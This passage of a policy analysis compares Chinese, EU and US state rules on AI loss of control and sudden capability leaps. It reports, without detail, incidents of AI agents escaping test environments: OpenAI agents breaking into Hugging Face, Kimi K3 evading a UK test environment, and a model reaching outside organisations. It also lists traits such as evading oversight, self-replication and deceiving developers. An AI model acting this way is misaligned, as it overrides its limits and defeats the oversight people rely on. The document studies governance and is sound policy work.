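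The Party press even allows researchers to discuss slowing down. In February 2026, People's Daily (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it was better to slow the pace slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into disaster. He doubted that training models on people's feedback, the usual way of teaching them human values, would work for superintelligence. China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), has "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. Zeng is hardly typical, however, as he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

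TC260 called for vigilance about AI that speeds up its own progress, but two months later Chinese companies were pursuing such AI. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports.

### A medium-to-low priority

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and plays a central role in AI standards and safety tests. According to AI Safety in China, the ranking was based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved.

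| Priority | Reasons for the rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI |
| Low | Limited reach or early technology | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

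CAICT rated loss of control as very high in severity and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But a ministry with a limited budget has good reason to deal first with harms that are already happening, and CAICT found many in its own tests. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two high risk and nine medium risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of their attempts.

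The method is biased against distant risks, though, because likelihood and maturity largely measure the same thing. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon. If an official scored each variable from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores, a chatbot leak might get 2 for severity and 5 for both likelihood and maturity, which makes 50. Loss of control might get 5 for severity and 1 for both likelihood and maturity, which makes 5. Without the maturity score, the leak would lead by 10 to 5.

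If a sudden leap raised both likelihood and maturity from 1 to 3, the score for loss of control would rise from 5 to 45, which would quickly change the ranking. The ranking makes sense only if officials can still prepare after the likelihood has risen, and TC260's sentence from two months earlier is a reason to doubt that they could.

The ranking also predates the break-in at Hugging Face. By CAICT's criteria, agents that escape their limits during a single task are now a risk that "already manifests" in current systems, so they might belong in the top class if CAICT judged the harm severe enough. The incident provides much less evidence about human-level AI that nobody can stop, and CAICT could reasonably leave that risk's ranking unchanged.

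Other Chinese experts want to prepare sooner. In the same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

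Zhou's proposal would do more against a sudden capability leap than most of the measures in the framework because it covers development as well as use. It would need a comprehensive AI law, and Chinese lawyers disagree about that. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but this is still some way from a bill. The conference's official summaries hardly mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concludes from this that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks and the top leadership was not yet involved.

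### Powerful but governable

The prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This helps explain how officials could both warn of loss of control and reject American warnings in the same week.

In September 2026, researchers at the US developer Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and the company's head called for slower development. China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal to slow down a "Cold War" tactic.

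On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He worried most that deepfakes and influence operations would destroy social stability, ranked cyber threats second, and did not mention extinction. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that his six main risks included threats to the security of the political regime. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure.

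TC260 released version 3.0 the next day, with its warning about AI that accelerates its own progress. The two texts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Chen oversees spies and political security while the committee handles technical standards. Neither wanted China to slow down. Beijing mainly rejected the American remedy, which it suspected would preserve an American lead.

President Trump had the same suspicion in reverse. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", compared fears about AI to hoaxes, and accused those who wanted to slow down of trying to stop American progress while the country was ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Because each side treats a call for caution as a trick to help the other, a joint slowdown is very hard to negotiate even if both privately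 believe in the danger.

Chinese writers have also presented loss of control as an American problem. Zhong blamed the Hugging Face incident on the US preference for market-led development with little attention to safety. But US policy does not explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the test environment of the UK's AI Security Institute a month later.

### Duties for AI agents

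The guidelines on AI agents are the best evidence that the principle of human control has practical consequences. The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities issued them in May 2026, The Straits Times reports. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

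If a hospital's AI purchasing agent starts ordering thousands of unneeded syringes, the hospital needs a record of orders, checked by a person or a program, to discover the problem. An employee then intervenes by pausing the agent, and blocks further orders by cancelling its access to the hospital's account. Recovery means returning the syringes and correcting the stock records. The duties make sense because each depends on a different tool, and a company with only a pause button lacks the tools for the others.

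They work less well if the agent becomes much more capable. A developer can get better at blocking an agent and still fall further behind if the agent gets better at evading the block more quickly. A duty to "improve" needs a minimum level, such as stopping an agent within a minute in a test where it tries to resist. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending patients' records to a stranger.

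A mandatory national standard may soon reinforce the guidelines. Meng (2026), in the *People's Daily* commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, mentions one on basic security requirements for agent applications. Meng describes its issue with the verb *xiàdá*, which usually refers to an order to draft a standard, so the text may not be finished. Companies must follow mandatory standards, but not TC260's framework. If this standard includes the duty to block and recover, loss of control will have moved from guidance to enforceable rules within about two years of first appearing in the framework.

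China has not adopted Anthropic's idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and provide for external bodies and security researchers to test open models. An occasional assessor would probably catch a missing stop button, but a monitor based at the company has a better chance of noticing that a model under development has suddenly become much more capable.

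### AI guardrails after the Xi–Trump meeting

Beijing and Washington agreed on 26 September 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump said the same day that he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little.

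Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted Trump and Xi's agreement among the major achievements of the trip. But neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

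In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Extending that understanding to require human involvement in all major military operations would be a large step, although "major" and "involved" can be interpreted loosely. For example, an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by software is involved in the decision.

Even a strict version would do little about a sudden leap, because it governs what armies let AI decide, and a leap would probably happen first in a company's laboratory. To cover that case, the two governments would have to tell each other when a model's abilities had jumped, and each would reveal its most valuable technical secret to its main rival.

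### Concern, diplomacy or state supervision

The diplomatic reading has considerable support. A government that wants others to join its institutions benefits from drawing attention to a frightening risk that crosses borders. Xi gave his July speech at an international conference just after China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and in it he offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Qing's warning about human survival supports the argument that AI needs global governance with China in a leading role, and that American export controls are part of the problem.

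The agent guidelines and CAICT's report are harder to explain as diplomacy. They concern Chinese developers and ministries, and a government interested only in its image abroad would not need to tell companies how to recover from an agent's mistakes. CAICT's middling rank would also be odd as propaganda, since CAICT could easily have ranked the risk higher to impress foreigners with China's concern.

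Other accounts emphasise the Party's hold on power. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control, and Newsweek Japan's *「AI暴走」論、中国は共産党体制への脅威を懸念* reports that Beijing fears AI could endanger Communist rule. Chen's essay fits this reading well. So do many of the proposed measures, because "human control" in a one-party state means in practice control by people who answer to the Party, and the monitoring that would reveal a disobedient model would also show the state what companies and their users are doing.

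The Party's desire for political control gives it strong reason to fear AI that acts independently, and does not make the technical concern false. There is little evidence of what Beijing would give up to prevent loss of control. It has asked companies for better monitoring and stop controls, which cost little and also make products more reliable. Neither Xi's remarks nor the *Qiushi* article includes a request for Chinese developers to delay a model, and only academics such as Zeng and Zhou have argued for slowing or suspending development.

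Chinese leaders therefore seem to take loss of control seriously enough to prepare for it, but not to risk falling behind the United States over it. The mandatory standard for agents could change that assessment. A record-keeping requirement would suit a state that mainly wants supervision, but a ban on selling any agent until its developer has shown that people can stop it would delay companies and raise their costs for the sake of control.

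## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

China's framework describes a sudden leap in capability but has no legal force. The European Union (EU) has a binding law, the AI Act, and a code of practice that helps companies comply with it. Both cover loss of control but do not mention a sudden leap, although several of their duties would help detect one.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act covers loss of control only as a kind of systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the legal definition. A systemic risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and companies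 that depend on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so if one company's model leapt far ahead, its rivals' models could stop meeting the standard without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed threshold reduces this problem, because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

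Like any rule based on the size of the training run, the presumption can miss a leap that comes from a better method. If a small laboratory trained a model with half the threshold amount of computation and it outperformed every other model, the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act, describes how a scientific panel can alert the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. But the panel can raise an alert only about abilities that somebody has noticed. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage in which the legislators accepted that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

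The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is also awkward for a leap that is "beyond-expectation", as TC260 put it, because a developer could argue that it had no way of foreseeing the harm. This defence seems weak for companies that signed the Code, because they have agreed to assess loss of control as a risk, even if they cannot say when it might occur. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects more broadly that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The flexibility helps with dangers that nobody listed when the law passed, but it means a company can't be sure in advance what it has to prevent.

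The Act's only direct reference to control is in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the law but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, in wording close to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a British summit in 2023. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators wrote that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, but did not discuss how fast either might increase.

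### Loss of control in the Code

The details are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

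Samwald and colleagues, who chaired the drafting, define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must always assess this risk and three others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

The word "reliably" in the definition sets a high standard, since people cannot reliably shut down a model that obeys a shutdown command in only 99 of 100 tests. The definition covers gradual loss of control less well. If a grid operator's staff can no longer balance the load by hand, the operator can still shut the software down, so the definition would barely apply.

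The drafters also list possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models and 13 features of their design or surroundings. The capabilities most relevant to control are:

- operating autonomously and planning over long periods
- recognising when someone is testing the model
- evading human oversight
- self-replication and self-improvement
- automating AI research and development

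The tendencies include power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the model's place. The surroundings include the model's access to tools and computing power and how closely people supervise it.

Because self-improvement and automated research are on the list, a signatory has to consider whether its models could speed up AI development. This requirement is more practical than TC260's general warning about recursive self-improvement, because the developer can measure how much of its research the models already do.

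### From risk tiers to a decision

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written an example of the safety framework that each signatory must adopt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, so it shows how a company could apply the Code but is not evidence of how any company has applied it. METR does not believe that the template is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

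METR copies the Code's definition of loss of control word for word and always selects the risk for assessment. The developer must then set risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A signatory may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for loss of control.

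METR's tier for cyberattacks is an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches it when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. A tier for loss of control is harder to define this way. A developer might set the tier at a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server in half of all attempts, but a model that could do this and never tried would be safer than a less capable one that tried every day. The Code therefore allows developers to include a model's tendencies in a tier, but not to base a tier on tendencies alone.

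Next, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 20% chance within six months and a 60% chance within a year, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. This is one of the more original parts of the Code because it requires a written forecast that others can later compare with events. If a company expected to reach a tier in two years and reached it in three months, the AI Office would have written evidence that progress had been faster than expected.

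The developer also has to test its models throughout their life. It runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at "trigger points" such as a certain amount of training computation, a new stage of development or access to new tools. METR's hypothetical developer tests at every doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in method), after each phase of further training, before giving the model new tools, and before using it for important internal work.

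Developers must carry out a full assessment at least before release. It includes both set tasks and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and developers must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. They normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it is. Otherwise, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risk again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

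The company makes this decision itself. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and a detailed justification, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Office can therefore discover a bad decision quickly, but usually only after the company has made it.

### Serious incidents

Signatories must also report serious incidents, with a deadline that depends on the harm. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

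| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A suspicion is enough to start the process if the link between model and harm is reasonably likely. Companies must then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

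The table has no separate row for loss of control. If an agent escapes and breaks into another company's systems, the second row applies. If the same agent refuses to shut down for three hours inside the laboratory and harms nobody, the Code probably treats it as a "near miss", meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. The developer must consider near misses in its risk assessments, but it has no deadline for reporting each one. This is a serious weakness because near misses are the best chance to learn about loss of control before it harms anyone.

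Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But the company filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so it is uncertain whether the omission broke the law.

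### A jump between tests or during training

The safety margin is the Code's best protection against a leap. Signatories must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for tests that failed to show a model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Suppose a dangerous tier begins when a model can complete 16-hour tasks, the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, and the next full assessment is six months away. Steady growth would multiply that length by about 2.8 before the assessment, so the developer should treat anything above 5.7 hours as too close. To allow for a sudden eightfold jump instead, it would have to lower that limit to two hours. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, and a company racing to release its next model has a reason to choose the higher limit.

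Trigger points based on training computation are also useful because they can catch a rise in capability before release, however fast it happens. But a doubling rule like METR's leaves the longest gap between tests at the end of training, when the model is most capable. In a 60-day training run at a steady pace, a developer that tests on day 30 will not reach the next doubling until day 60. METR partly addresses this by adding a test whenever the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but this helps only if someone runs the benchmarks during those 30 days.

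The developer must also tell the AI Office about possible causes of a leap. Its Model Report should cover new designs that make models much more capable or efficient, and newly found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to factors such as its size or training data. The report must also describe how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems in that work. A regulator who learns that a new design achieves the same ability with a tenth of the computation can expect a leap before it happens.

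Samwald and colleagues include "high velocity" among the features that can make a risk systemic, meaning that the risk may develop faster than people can respond. This describes the speed of the danger rather than the growth of the capability behind it. The drafters also want companies to identify risks by extrapolating from current trends in research and adoption, which a sudden leap in capability would break.

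Several other provisions suit steady growth in capability much better than a sudden leap. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and generally review their whole framework every twelve. They need to define only one tier above a model's present level, so a large leap could carry the model past every tier for which the company has planned safeguards. If a model already on the market proves much more capable than the company thought, the company must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time". The Code sets no fixed deadline for that update, although it gives companies ten days to report a death. The rule is stricter for deliberate changes, because the company must finish a new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

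The largest gap concerns unreleased models. The duties to test and to keep risks acceptable apply during development too, but the Model Report is not due until release. A developer could use a new model for its own research for months before then. The AI Office would probably know from the notification about training computation that the model existed, but it would have to ask for the test results. If recursive self-improvement causes a leap, the leap will probably happen during such a period of internal use.

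The chairs of the drafting groups wanted the Commission to be able, in very rare cases, to make emergency changes to the Code that take effect immediately. This would help if a capability leap made some of the rules obsolete, but the Commission would first have to find out about it.

### The objection that the definition is too vague

The main criticism of the Code's entry on loss of control comes from people who take the risk seriously. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in Apollo Research's playbook that policymakers still have no definition they can act on. They warn that officials may "cry wolf" over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones. The Code's definition, for instance, can include reversible losses of control, such as an agent ignoring its operators for a weekend, while the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report does not.

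Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The weekend agent would be a deviation, so officials could record it without declaring an emergency.

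These degrees are good for describing events afterwards, but they are less useful to a signatory deciding whether to release a model, because they depend on how much damage occurs and how hard it is to stop. The same escape might turn out to be a deviation or something far worse. The Code's tiers avoid this problem because they depend on abilities that a developer can test beforehand. A broad definition is therefore defensible, provided that companies make the tiers precise.

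The playbook's practical advice is more relevant to sudden leaps. Researchers poorly understand which abilities lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. A purchasing agent that can't approve payments above €500 keeps the same limit after a leap, even if nobody has noticed the leap. The protection is incomplete because, as Stix and colleagues foresee, a more capable agent might persuade an employee to raise the limit. The Code lists access to tools and the level of oversight among its sources of risk, but a company can't use them in place of capability to define its tiers.

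### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office had few staff for this work, with 36 in its evaluation unit in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

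The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postpones the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, Gao reports. The delayed rules cover particular uses of AI. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, news emerged that the Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a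 model that gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked about the number of incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission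 compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The Commission's position has some support in the legal texts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so the legislators apparently considered accidents that happen before release. The Commission's own guidelines, which METR quotes, require continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. But neither a recital nor a guideline can override an exemption in the law itself, and the courts may have to settle the question.

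*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. The signatories of an open letter described by Uuk want full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' claims about computation and test results independently, because the strictest duties now depend on what developers declare. Independent checks would help particularly with sudden capability leaps, since a developer that has misjudged its own model will declare its wrong assessment in good faith.

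How early the Commission can act depends on how this legal argument is resolved. Under the unnamed official's reading, it has to wait until a model has escaped and done damage in the EU. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could also count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accept that view, the Commission could penalise a developer for failing to prepare for a capability leap inside its own laboratory.

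## United States state laws and federal proposals

The United States has no federal statute on loss of control over AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover it. The three laws use nearly identical definitions, and all of them regulate models that a company uses only internally, the area where the EU's rules are weakest. Members of Congress have proposed broader definitions and far stronger government powers, including the power to order a model shut down, but Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

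### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. In the law's opening findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature names "loss of control" as a possible cause of catastrophe, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. It relies on a state report about frontier AI and testimony at its own hearings, and cites no particular test or incident.

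Most of the duties in the law depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
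- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The legislators did not define control or what counts as evading it. If a model kept running for ten minutes after a stop command before stopping, a court would have to decide whether it had evaded control. In practice, the high casualty and damage thresholds separate serious cases from trivial ones. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, so an incident that cut a developer's market value by $5 billion could still fall below the thresholds.

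The single-incident rule also does not cover gradual loss of control, unless it ends in a disaster. The word "foreseeable" raises the same difficulty for sudden leaps as it does in the EU's AI Act.

### Which incidents a developer must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

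- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

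The entry on loss of control has a much lower threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk, because one injury is enough. If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignored its stop button and broke a worker's wrist, the model's developer would probably have to report it. The developer might not have to report a model that copied itself to outside servers and ran there for three weeks without hurting anyone, although that would be a much better warning of a catastrophe.

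Of the four kinds of incident reportable under SB 53, only deception can be reportable before any harm occurs. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report every successful test for deception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because the test was not designed to elicit deception, the exception would probably not have covered any deception of OpenAI. A break-in of that kind would not be reportable if it involved no deception, no injury and no damage above $1 billion.

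### What New York and Illinois added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She later signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same casualty and damage figures, wording on evading control and four kinds of incident as California's law.

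Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes in the state's two chambers as 52 to 5 and 110 to 0. The bill's text, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also keeps California's definitions.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the duties on safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
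| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
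| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| First official summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The 72-hour deadline is a clear improvement because an escaped model can copy itself within hours, and other developers may be running similar models with the same weakness. New York and Illinois also start the 72-hour period when a developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by extending its internal investigation.

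New York's other useful addition is an office that can write regulations and consider further reporting duties. If models improved much faster than expected, the office could ask developers for more information without waiting for the legislature. Large developers fund the office and may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners and a contact for officials. Officials would then have someone to call in an emergency, although the statement does not have to describe the model.

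Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The developer must also let the auditor see unredacted documents, including those the public can see only in part. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, so a company could pass even if its newest model was far more capable than anyone had realised, provided it had run the tests its framework required. Because the audit is annual, it is better suited to checking whether a company keeps its commitments than to detecting a sudden leap in capability.

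Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a "core regulatory template". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, worry more about an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The definitions support the first description, and the differences in deadlines and audits partly support the second. A developer that sells in all three states can send every report within 72 hours and arrange one audit.

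### Models that stay inside the company

All three laws cover internal use of models. Each defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its release. Each requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. These developers must also review their safety assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

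Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's Code doesn't require comparable regular summaries, and its Model Report is due only at release. If a company used an unreleased model for AI research, California officials might therefore learn of the risk before EU officials.

Three months is also a reasonable interval between summaries if progress is steady. An ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. If AI research by AI shortened the doubling time to one month, the ability would grow eightfold between summaries, and the three-month schedule would work about as well as yearly reviews do at the old pace.

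The duty to submit these summaries applies to "any assessment" a developer has made, so a company that does few assessments has little to report. California lets a company set a different reasonable schedule on its own, while New York and Illinois require the authorities to agree. All three laws exempt the summaries from public disclosure, which protects trade secrets but keeps the evidence of a leap from outside researchers who might recognise it.

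### No duty depends on the speed of change

California's legislators referred to speed in their findings. They described the frontier of AI as "rapidly evolving" and wanted incident reports to help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". New York's legislators repeated the second phrase. The California, New York and Illinois laws impose no duty that depends on how fast a model has improved. A developer whose model's abilities rose eightfold in a month would have no incident to report if the model harmed and deceived nobody.

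Developers have to define their own capability thresholds and explain what would make them update their frameworks. A cautious company could commit to stopping and reassessing whenever a model exceeds the company's forecasts by a certain amount. A large developer would then have to keep that commitment, because it can be fined for breaking its own framework. A less cautious company could promise only a yearly review, which is the legal minimum.

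The state laws' definition of a frontier model covers some capability leaps. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A leap that came from heavy additional training could therefore bring a model under the laws. But a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three state laws, however capable it was. Extra computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the total, so improvements from it wouldn't bring a model under the laws either. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

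A small company whose breakthrough model exceeds the computation threshold must report incidents even if its annual revenue is below $500 million, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act.

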